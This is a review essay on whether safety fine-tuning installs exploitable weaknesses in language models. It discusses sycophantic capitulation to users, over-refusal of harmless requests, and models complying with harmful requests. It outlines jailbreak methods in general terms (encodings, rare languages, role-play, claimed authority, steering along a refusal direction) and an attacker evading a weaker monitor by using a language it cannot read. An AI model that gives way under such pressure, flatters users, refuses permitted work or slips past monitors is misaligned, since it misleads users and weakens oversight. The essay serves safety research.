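# Whether safety fine-tuning creates behaviours that adversarial pressure can exploit

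## Safety fine-tuning, adversarial pressure and what is being claimed

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers use safety fine-tuning to train it to avoid harmful output. This training is why a chatbot declines some requests and softens its answers to others. Adversarial pressure is input chosen to move a model away from this trained behaviour. People insist, flatter, claim authority, appeal to morality or put the request in an unusual form, and they often succeed. A successful attempt is commonly called a jailbreak.

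Researchers agree that jailbreaks work but disagree about why. Safety fine-tuning may cover too few cases, or it may teach the model habits that a hostile user can exploit, such as giving in when a user is displeased or refusing in response to certain cues. An installed weakness is an exploitable behaviour that the tuning created or strengthened, while an inherited tendency is one the model already had before tuning. Telling them apart requires knowing how developers build a model and when they add safety data.

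### The training pipeline

Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Midtraining adds another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, maths and question answering, and is followed by a short stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been tuned to act as an assistant. It has still seen some assistant-style text, because the Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data.

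Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. For a harmful request, the developer usually wants a refusal. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, contains about 2.27 million prompts. Roughly 90,000 of them, or 4%, come from three safety collections.

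The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model towards responses that raters prefer or a scoring model ranks higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on comparisons between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. About 11,900 of the 200,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's DPO set (about 6%) come from safety collections.

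What a model learns from a preference pair depends on how developers choose the two responses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) creates a pair from a harmful prompt when the model has produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, and marks the refusal as the chosen response. The Olmo team took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a much smaller one for every prompt. Their safety prompts therefore train the model towards the larger model's answer, whether or not it is a refusal.

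The final stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer against a reference or a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Olmo 3's prompts for this stage cover maths, coding, following precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. Another language model grades the chat replies for quality, comparing them with a reference answer where the prompt has one. The kinds of reply it scores highly can still shape how the model responds to users.

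Safety data can also be added before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds it between pretraining and SFT, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) adds it during pretraining.

### Refusing, deflecting and giving way

A refusal is an explicit no, as when a model declines to write an essay that a student will hand in as their own. Deflection avoids the request by hedging, changing the subject or giving a partial reply. For example, the model might give the student general advice on structure but no essay. Developers now train models to give similar responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move from flat refusals towards cautions, safer alternatives and whatever relevant information the safety rules allow.

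Anyone who counts only refusals will misjudge how safe a model is. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, when given harmful requests directly, explicitly refused 46.0% of the time and gave a successful harmful answer 2.7% of the time. Around half of the replies were neither. Some of those may be deflections, and others may be failed attempts to help.

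Deference is a shift in a model's answer towards a claim already in the prompt. For example, a user says they think Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for the capital, and a model that would otherwise have answered Canberra answers Sydney. Capitulation happens a turn later, when the model has answered Canberra but drops that answer after the user says it doesn't sound right. Sycophancy includes both, and more broadly any agreement with a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

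The two need separate measurements. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, define for deference a gap, the lead in log-probability that the model's own answer has over the suggested one, and a push, the amount by which the suggestion shrinks that lead:

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A model can switch to the user's suggested answer only if the user's claim shifts its confidence by at least the original gap between the two answers. So one model may change its answers less often than another merely because it was more confident in them initially, even if both give the user's claim the same weight.

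Capitulation is hard to measure because a changed answer may be an improvement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single flip rate counts models that correct themselves together with models that cave in. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also distinguishes moving to a wrong answer from withdrawing an answer without offering another. Merging these two cases can reverse the result of a comparison.

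Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it later receives. A model that learned arithmetic from problems written in digits may fail on the same problems in Roman numerals. It fails because it had too little training on Roman numerals, not because training taught it a bad habit. Some researchers think the same kind of gap is enough to explain jailbreaks.

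### Three claims in one

The statement that safety tuning creates exploitable behaviour bundles together three claims, and writers often present evidence for one as if it settled them all:

1. Post-training installs a behaviour that the base model lacked or showed more weakly.
2. The safety data installs it, and not the far larger body of data that teaches the model to be helpful.
3. An adversary can use the behaviour to get a worse result than a suitable comparison model would give under the same pressure.

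*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that the DPO stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had unintentionally made the model willing to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contained distracting material. This is good evidence that post-training created the behaviour, but it does not show that safety data was responsible. The DPO set held 378,341 pairs, in which GPT-4o had graded answers from a pool of twenty models, and the behaviour alone does not reveal which pairs caused it. Safety prompts are a small minority in sets of this kind (4% and 6% in the Olmo 3 examples above), so comparing a model before and after post-training mostly tests the effects of other data.

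The effect of the safety data can be isolated by training again without it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe from which Olmo 3 took its safety prompts, did this at the SFT stage. The safety average changed and most other skills stayed about the same, which suggests that removing the safety data allows a clean comparison. The result is not evidence about capitulation, which benchmarks of maths or general chat do not measure.

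### Worse than which model?

Comparing a safety-tuned model with its base model is a poor way to isolate the effect of safety tuning. A base model may fail to produce a harmful answer simply because it rambles. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of safety data from that of the rest of post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them and the finished Instruct model to 3.9%. When the base model was trained only with reinforcement learning on general prompts, with no supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 55.7%. Comparing that model with its base would correctly show that post-training increased harmful compliance, but safety tuning played no part in the increase.

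A better comparison is with a model that has the same base and helpfulness data but no safety data. Zhao and colleagues come close to this by fine-tuning Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 10,000 examples, using only general data, equal parts general and safety data, or only safety data. The answers in the training data came either from the model itself or from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests, including both direct requests and jailbreaks, that the models answered with harmful output, averaged over seven benchmarks.

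| Base model and source of training answers | General data only | Half safety data | Safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, own | 26.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Claude | 37.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, own | 13.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Claude | 29.1 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, own | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude | 20.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

These models, tuned only for helpfulness, complied with 12% to 37% of harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a compliance rate of about 70% for Mistral-7B-Instruct on a benchmark of harmful requests, but the developer has not disclosed how it tuned that model, so the result cannot be attributed to helpfulness training alone. The rate evidently varies with the base model, the training answers and the test, so researchers have to measure it each time.

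Still, the helpful-only model complies with a fair share of harmful requests, so a successful attack on a safety-tuned model does not by itself show that safety tuning created a weakness. If an attack gets harmful answers from both models on a quarter of requests, it has removed the protection that safety tuning added, but this doesn't show that the tuning made the model worse. Showing that would require the safety-tuned model to comply more often than the helpful-only model under the same attack. The table has one such case, the 8B model trained on its own answers, which complied with 12.6% of requests with half safety data, against 11.6% for its helpful-only counterpart. A difference of one percentage point on roughly two thousand prompts is about what chance would produce.

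Harmful compliance is therefore an unpromising place to look for a weakness created by safety fine-tuning. Such a weakness should be easier to see in behaviour that the helpful-only comparison model gets right, such as keeping a correct answer when a user objects. If both models correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, but only the safety-tuned model changes its answer after the same objection, it has become less able to keep a correct answer under pressure.

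Refusals of harmless requests are another behaviour that safety fine-tuning may create and attackers may exploit. A model that has seen no refusals in training should seldom refuse, so refusals that a prompt can trigger are fairly direct evidence that the safety data caused them. When Zhao and colleagues midtrained a model on unsafe prompts alone, the attack success rate fell to zero, but refusals of harmless requests rose sharply and general performance dropped. Users gain little by making their own assistants refuse, but an outsider might gain a good deal. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seller who plants text in a product page for a customer's shopping assistant to read. Planted text could in principle trigger a refusal as well as a recommendation.

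The third candidate is that teaching a model which character to avoid may make that character easier to bring out with prompts. This idea rests partly on a formal argument about prompting. The relevant comparison is how much prompting each model needs before the character appears.

### How *Jailbroken* set the terms

Much of the vocabulary of this debate dates from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. They tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' safety tests. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at beforehand, at least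 one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Wei and colleagues' first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. Wei and colleagues tested this by altering attacks while keeping their form. One attack that set instruction following against refusal succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-4, but on none when they inverted its instructions.

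The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data is far broader than safety data, so a model acquires skills that safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and most of its replies were unclear because it could not read the encoding. Because the more capable model was more vulnerable, the authors concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

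Neither explanation requires the safety data to have installed a weakness. Under competing objectives, attacks exploit what the model learned from pretraining and instruction following, while under mismatched generalisation they succeed where safety examples are missing. But one observation in the paper suggests that safety training left a habit behind. Claude resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless control request presented as the same kind of role-play, so the form of the prompt may have been enough to trigger refusal. Wei and colleagues could not investigate the cause because they had access only to finished commercial models, with no versions trained without safety data. They acknowledged that their confirmation of both hypotheses was indirect.

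### Four views

Later work falls into four positions on the three claims. The installed view accepts all three, holding that tuning teaches the model a reflex, or a character to avoid, and that an adversary can then trigger the reflex or summon the character. The generalisation-gap view, which develops the idea of mismatched generalisation, holds that safety training protects a model on inputs similar to its training examples and has no effect, good or bad, on other inputs. The reward-driven view is that models give in because training rewarded agreeable answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users more than doubled after DPO in OLMo 3 7B, which would fit this view. The inherited view is that the tendency to give in comes from the base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*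 (2026) supports it with evidence that deference and capitulation appear before post-training in most of the model families it traces, and that later stages raise or lower the amount.

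## The case that tuning itself creates the weakness

To avoid a kind of text, a model has to be able to tell it from other text. On the installed view, this ability creates a risk, because the more sharply a model separates good behaviour from bad, the less prompting an adversary may need to move it from one to the other. If so, safety fine-tuning would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger deliberately.

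The most careful argument that tuning itself creates the weakness is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, which later writers on the subject rely on, sometimes for stronger claims than it can support.

### The model as a mixture

The framework starts with a scoring function that rates every sentence between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's expected score is the average over the sentences it might write next. Wolf and colleagues then treat the model as a weighted mixture of two sources of text:

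P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The components are like two groups of writers behind the training data, one rude and one polite. With no prompt, a model with a small α writes like the polite group nearly all the time. After a string of insults, the rude group becomes the more likely source of the text so far, so the model continues more as that group would.

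How fast this happens depends on how different the two components are. Wolf and colleagues call them β-distinguishable if, in text drawn from the ill-behaved component, each further sentence favours that component over the other by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. (A nat is a unit of evidence on the natural-log scale. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

Now let γ be a negative number, and suppose that the ill-behaved component's expected score is at most γ after any prompt whatever. The main theorem says that if α is above zero and the components are β-distinguishable, then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

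(1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The proof starts with texts of n sentences drawn from the ill-behaved component. By the definition of β, these texts raise the log-odds of that component by more than βn nats on average, so the increase from at least one text must exceed βn nats. Used as a prompt, that text multiplies the component's odds by more than e^(βn). Once those odds are high enough, the model's next sentence is close to what the ill-behaved component alone would produce.

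The result is uncomfortable for developers because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α to a thousandth of its value adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts the ill-behaved component's starting weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimate β at 5 to 20, so a handful of sentences would be enough.

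Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two, so that condition assumes little, but the others are demanding. The ill-behaved component has to score badly after every possible prompt, even a kind one, and each sentence of its text has to add new evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence may shrink as the text grows, provided it shrinks slowly enough for the total to keep rising without limit. They concede that there is no natural way to extract such components from a real model, and they use fine-tuned copies as stand-ins.

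The theorem guarantees that a long enough prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component. Suppose that component swears in 60% of its sentences whatever the prompt, and that a sentence scores −1 with swearing and +1 without. Then γ is −0.2, and the theorem guarantees that a prompt can make the model swear in about 60% of its sentences. It doesn't guarantee a rate of 99%, or anything about a particular sentence. People often misquote the theorem as saying that a long enough prompt can make any possible behaviour as probable as the attacker likes. The mistake is understandable, since the paper's abstract describes a probability that increases with the length of the prompt. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* made this claim, then withdrew it after rereading the paper.

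### Rarer but easier to reach

The theorem applies to untuned models as well as tuned ones, so it can't by itself show that tuning makes a model easier to exploit. If tuning lowers α and leaves β unchanged, the formula implies that an attack needs a longer prompt, which makes the tuned model safer. For tuning to create the weakness, it must also raise β by enough to outweigh the drop in α.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much is enough. Write b for the evidence, in nats, that each sentence of the prompt supplies. Then after n sentences:

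odds of the bad component = prior odds × e^(b·n)

Suppose that before tuning, the bad component has a prior of 10⁻³ and each adversarial sentence adds b = 0.5 nats to its log-odds. The odds become even when b·n, the total over n sentences, reaches ln 1,000, or 6.9, which takes about 14 sentences. Tuning then cuts the prior to 10⁻⁶ but doubles b to 1. Now b·n has to reach 13.8, which again takes about 14 sentences. The tuned model misbehaves a thousand times less often without adversarial pressure, but an adversary needs just as many sentences as before to reach even odds.

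Even odds are only one possible target, so the table gives the number of sentences needed to bring the bad component to three different weights.

| Illustrative model | 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning (prior 10⁻³, b = 0.5) | 4.6 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| Tuned, b unchanged (prior 10⁻⁶, b = 0.5) | 18.4 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| Tuned, b doubled (prior 10⁻⁶, b = 1) | 9.2 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| Tuned, b quadrupled (prior 10⁻⁶, b = 2) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

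If b doubles, whether tuning helps depends on how reliably the attacker needs to succeed. An attacker who can try a hundred times and needs only one success can accept a 1% chance per attempt, and reaching that chance takes twice as long with the tuned model. An attacker who needs the bad behaviour to occur reliably gets it sooner from the tuned model. The tuned model loses its whole advantage at the 1% mark only when b has quadrupled. For tuning to create a weakness, β must therefore rise enough to outweigh the fall in α, and how much is enough depends on the attack.

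### One pair of Llama models

Wolf and colleagues' evidence that tuning raises β comes from Llama 2 13B and its chat version. They prompted each model with text that expressed a bad trait, either a disagreeable character or hostility to immigration, and measured how quickly its predictions converged on those of a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They estimated β at 1 to 2 for the base model and about five times as high for the chat model. They suggest that RLHF may lower the probability of bad behaviour while making it more distinguishable. They put this more boldly in the abstract, as a hint at how RLHF leaves models prone to bad behaviour, than in the discussion section, where they call it "an open conjecture".

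A conjecture is all that the experiment can support. After a single sentence of such text the base model was already giving bad replies, while the chat model's replies were still all good. The chat model gave way after about three sentences. Whatever tuning did to β, then, it lowered α by more than enough to make up for it, and the tuned model was the harder of the two to turn. (The base model isn't a demanding rival, since most of its other replies were irrelevant rather than good.)

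The fivefold figure is also shaky. The prompts for the two models differed in layout, and the layout used on the chat model overcame its training. When given text in the plain layout used on the base model, the chat model kept behaving well enough that Wolf and colleagues used it as their stand-in for the *well-behaved* component in another test. A prompt format that works quickly produces a steep curve, and therefore a high estimate of β. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

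Each estimate in the experiment averages ten sampled texts, and neither trait involves a harmful request. It is also unknown how much the safety data contributed to the result, as in any comparison of a base model with its chat version.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers a better way to measure this. It models in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt) as Bayesian updating, with one term for the prior and another for how efficiently the model learns from each example. These terms correspond roughly to α and β, so fitting the law to matched models with and without safety data would come close to testing the conjecture directly. Arora and colleagues suppressed a behaviour with SFT or DPO, then supplied examples that brought it back, and the law predicted when it would return. They take this as a sign that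 post-training does little for safety. That may be right, but a behaviour that survives suppression is one the model already had and tuning failed to remove. Tuning would have created a weakness only if the behaviour came back after fewer examples than it needed before tuning.

### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) make a broader version of the argument, without a theorem, in their opinion column *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They propose that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for someone else to reverse those values. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, so alignment training teaches a model the contrast between the two. Once the model represents that contrast separately from everything else it knows, an adversary can target the contrast and reverse it.

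This is a more interesting claim than that aligned models can fail. If good and bad are tangled up with grammar, topic and general competence, an attempt to reverse the model's values will damage the rest as well, and the adversary gets a model that is bad in both senses. If they are neatly separated, the adversary gets a fluent, capable model with the opposite values. West and Aydin give three illustrations:

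- **Tampering with the model.** An adversary with access to the network's internal state shifts it along the direction that separates good from bad. In a better-aligned model this direction should be more accurate, so the shift should work better.
- **Tampering with the prompt.** A jailbreak draws out an opposing persona, and a sharper sense of good and bad should make the persona easier to summon.
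- **Tampering with the output.** The adversary leaves the model alone and trains a second model to rewrite its answers in line with other values. A better-aligned model should supply better material for training the rewriter.

Only the second has had anything like a test, in Wolf and colleagues' comparison of the two Llama models. West and Aydin cite it as theoretical and empirical evidence of the dilemma, which overstates a conjecture. They also repeat the common misquotation that jailbreaks can amplify any remaining misalignment "arbitrarily much".

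For the first illustration, West and Aydin cite good evidence that shifts of this kind work on sycophancy and other behaviours, and researchers have reported such a direction for refusal. To support the paradox, West and Aydin would also need evidence that the same shift works *better* on a better-aligned model. They cite none, and no direct test of this or of the third illustration seems to have appeared since.

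Some recent evidence supports one premise of the third illustration, that better-aligned models more readily bring a text into line with their own values. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that models handle text less faithfully when it opposes what their training favours, and that the gap widens as models become more capable and more safety-aligned. For Llama 3.1, the gap grows from 7.2 percentage points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, and for the DPO versions of Olmo 3, from 11.3 at 7 billion to 24.7 at 32 billion. But these comparisons are between small and large models, so they can't separate the effect of alignment from that of size. They also didn't involve training a rewriter and checking whether it improved.

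The paradox also depends on an ambiguous phrase. "A sharper sense of good and bad" could mean that one can read the difference more accurately from the model's internal state, that good and bad text differ more in the probabilities the model gives them (which is β), or that a push along the internal axis changes the model's behaviour more. An increase in one of these doesn't guarantee an increase in the others, so a model that distinguishes good from bad more accurately isn't necessarily easier to push into bad behaviour.

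Tuning may add little in the first of these meanings. Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate good statements from bad ones using the internal states of LLaMA models, across 100 behaviours. The classifiers averaged about 95% accuracy at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models appear to have been base models, without any chat tuning. If so, the clean axis that West and Aydin attribute to alignment, and that an adversary can exploit, came mostly from pretraining.

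### The Waluigi effect

An earlier, informal version of these arguments appears in Nardo's (2023) LessWrong post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit, and gives three reasons. First, rules tend to appear in text near violations of them, so a forum's ban on a topic is a sign that people there discuss it. Second, stories pair heroes with villains who invert their traits. Third, specifying a character takes a lot of information, but once that is done, specifying its opposite takes little more. On this account, RLHF would not remove a villain who pretends to be the hero, because the pretender gives the answers that raters reward.

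The argument depends mostly on the third reason, and a reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, finds two gaps in it. The first is that many properties have no single opposite. Gandalf's, for example, might be Saruman or Sauron. The second, more serious gap is that the adversary saves effort only when the character is hard to specify in the first place. A model trained on internet text can already be unkind on request, so training it to be kind doesn't make unkindness any easier to elicit. Giving harmful information to someone who asks for it looks like a similarly simple behaviour, so the argument is weakest for the behaviour that safety tuning mostly targets. The reply also notes, in a footnote, that the argument leaves out the effort of getting past the training. The effort of summoning the villain from scratch should be compared with the effort of a jailbreak *plus* the change of sign.

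Nardo further conjectured that conversations drift towards the villain and stay there, because a single wicked line rules out the hero, but a villain can pretend to be polite for any number of lines. Commenters answered with a toy case in which the hero always writes A, the villain writes A or B with equal chance, and the two start at even odds. Every A then doubles the odds of the hero, and the chance of ever seeing a B never exceeds 50%. Others defended the conjecture by arguing that a model with a limited context eventually loses the accumulated evidence. Nardo concluded that the drift is not inevitable. Another commenter asked how RLHF would strengthen a pretender whose outputs during training were the same as the hero's. This is a good question, because training can favour one character over another only where they behave differently.

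Wolf and colleagues cite Nardo for the idea of a model as a superposition of personas, but their Behavior Expectation Bounds theorem doesn't cover Nardo's Waluigi villain, which behaves perfectly until the right moment. The theorem assumes an ill-behaved component that scores badly after every prompt and whose text reveals it at a steady rate.

### What the attacker has to pay

Even if the conjecture is true and tuning shortens the prompt an adversary needs, the adversary still has to find that prompt. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* compares this to cryptography. Every password-protected system has an input that opens it, the password, and nobody considers this a defect, because the system's security lies in how hard the password is to find. Length is a poor guide to that difficulty, since a password of only twelve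 characters can be hard to find.

Wolf and colleagues could find their prompts easily because they had the model's weights and could make a stand-in for its ill-behaved component. They acknowledge that the component isn't accessible in real applications. An outsider who can only send messages to a commercial model has less information, though Wei and colleagues' attacks succeeded with only that access. The objection about search effort changes the question to whether working prompts are easier to find for the tuned model than for its helpful-only counterpart. Unless they are, tuning hasn't created a meaningful weakness, and the theorem does not address how hard they are to find.

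The framework also implies that a model becomes harder to attack when it holds its ground. In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text that it continues. A refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker has to counteract that evidence. Wolf and colleagues' estimates for the disagreeable trait imply that each sentence of good reply can add about one and a half sentences to the prompt length at which their theorem guarantees success, ignoring some smaller terms. By the same logic, a bad reply left in the conversation reduces how much the attacker has to add. A model's readiness to give in would then affect the rest of the conversation as well as the immediate answer.

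Clean separation also helps the defender, for the same reason it is supposed to help the attacker. In the worked example, a prompt that brings the tuned model to even odds has to be about a million times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. A monitor that compared the two probabilities would detect the same million-to-one ratio. Raising b shortens the prompt the attacker needs but makes it more conspicuous per sentence. The monitor would have false alarms, because novelists and historians write a great deal of text that resembles the bad component, and the ratio doesn't show why someone is writing it.

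Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers should control models while they run, for instance by adjusting internal states. This is West and Aydin's first kind of tampering, used for defence instead of attack. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggests that a model combined with monitoring and feedback may fall outside the theorem's assumptions, and points to work by Christina Lu and colleagues on stabilising a model's default assistant persona. Such defences depend on who runs the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can keep a monitor in place, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. They can also retrain the model directly, so they don't need a clever prompt.

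## The case that the failures are ordinary distribution shift

Some jailbreaks only restate a harmful request in another language or format, with no attempt at persuasion, and a model that refused the plain version answers it. On the distribution-shift view, most jailbreaks work for the same reason. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble its training examples and leaves its behaviour unchanged elsewhere. The training itself therefore gives an adversary nothing to exploit, and the adversary only has to find an input that the training didn't cover.

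### How far safety data reaches

Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training because it uses far more text. The 7B Olmo 3 Think model had roughly one safety prompt in its SFT set for every 65 million tokens of pretraining. To predict that much text, a model has to handle many languages, as well as code, verse, legal forms and exam papers. Nobody could write example refusals for all of these, so developers rely on the model to generalise from the examples it was given. Wei and colleagues call the failures mismatched generalisation.

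A simple formula captures the view. For a harmful request in some form x, let c(x) be the rate at which the helpful-only model complies. Let r(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the reach of safety training, meaning the share of that compliance it removes. Then:

compliance of the safety-tuned model = c(x) · (1 − r(x))

Because r is never negative, the safety-tuned model never complies more often than its helpful-only counterpart. If safety tuning made the model more likely to comply with some form of harmful request, r would be negative for that form. The table uses invented numbers to show how the formula works.

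| Form of the request | Helpful-only model complies, c | Reach, r | Safety-tuned model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 40% | 0.9 | 4% |
| A less common language | 30% | 0.2 | 24% |
| A cipher the model can barely read | 2% | 0 | 2% |

If this view is right, attacks should work best in cases like the middle row, where the model learned the form well enough in pretraining to do the task but safety data hardly covers that form. Attacks also fail when the model can't read the form, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't decode the requests that GPT-4 answered.

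If the failures are ordinary distribution shift, they should occur mostly on forms of input that the safety data left out. They should also occur when nobody is flattering the model, insisting or claiming authority, and they should become rarer when developers add examples of the missing forms.

### Failures without pressure

The clearest support for this view comes from prompts without social pressure. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) tested 13 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 1,442 malicious queries. They asked each query directly, as a multiple-choice question with a harmful answer and a harmless one, and as a request to judge whether a given answer was safe. Most models did well on the direct queries but much worse at choosing and judging. Mou and colleagues suggest that developers designed safety training for writing answers, not for assessing them. This is better evidence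 about generalisation than about misuse, because a model that picks the harmful option gives the user only text that was already in the prompt.

Protection also varies widely within a single kind of test. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation covering areas such as jailbreak resistance, measured the gap between each model's best and worst categories within a test. The gap averaged 47 percentage points for jailbreak resistance but only 13.6 for general robustness to unfamiliar inputs. Grok 3, xAI's model, scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others. The paper likens current alignment methods to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

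But outsiders don't know what xAI trained Grok 3 on, so they can't check whether the low-scoring categories were rare in its safety data. Those categories might just be harder. If researchers call an input unfamiliar because the model failed on it, the prediction that models fail more often on unfamiliar inputs can never turn out wrong. A fair test would use a model with public training data and a measure of unfamiliarity chosen before anyone runs the attacks.

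### Adding the missing examples

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 forum post, lists rare languages, changes of tense, encodings and unusual file formats among the attacks of past years. The first two fit the distribution-shift view because translating a request into Zulu or putting it in the past tense gives the model no reason to help.

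The post then describes a cycle in which developers patched one technique, attackers found another, and once developers patched that too, attackers combined old ones. The language problem also has a newer form, now that companies run separate monitoring models alongside the main one. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that an attacker could converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

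Like the patching, a more controlled result suggests that added examples help. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) trained OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, to resist attacks, then tested it on harmful requests that had not appeared in training. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against other kinds, but training against a mixture protected the model against every variant tested.

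More varied training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added different kinds of safety data to the training of guard models, which check another model's conversations for problems. Detection of scheming improved consistently, but detection of some other kinds of failure stayed the same or got worse. Guard models classify text rather than answer requests, so the result may not carry over to chat models. But it is evidence against the simplest version of the view, that broadening the data always broadens the protection.

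### Combining changes

If safety training covers changes to a prompt one at a time, a model may still fail when several occur together. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Their starting point is that reinforcement learning gives a model no new abilities and only changes how often it uses the ones it has. The ability to produce harmful text would then survive safety training, ready to return on inputs unlike the training examples. (The work they cite for this concerns reasoning tasks, so they are applying it to safety by analogy.)

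The experiment used ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm and changed them in three ways. Two of the changes altered the form of the task, and the third added a claim of professional authority. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers.

| Changes made to the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One change of form | 14.3% |
| That change plus claimed authority | 28.6% |
| The other change of form plus claimed authority | 42.9% |
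| Both changes of form | 71.4% |
| All three | 71.4% |

The last two rows best support the distribution-shift view. Adding claimed authority, a kind of social pressure, to the two changes of form did not increase their effect.

Every rate that Shida and colleagues report is a whole number of categories out of seven (one for 14.3%, five for 71.4%), so the 70 prompts seem to have supplied only seven data points per condition. With so few, a gap as large as that between one and five would arise by chance about one time in ten. Shida and colleagues, who work at a security company, also claim that the model resists each of the three changes separately, but they reported only one change by itself, so the claim is untested for the other two. They studied a single model and had no helpful-only version to compare it with.

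Their own explanation isn't quite distribution shift either. They think the extra tasks take up reasoning that the model would otherwise apply to safety. To distinguish the two explanations, one could test complicated prompts of a kind common in safety data, which would overload the model without being unfamiliar, and simple prompts in a form that safety data neglects, which would be unfamiliar without overloading it.

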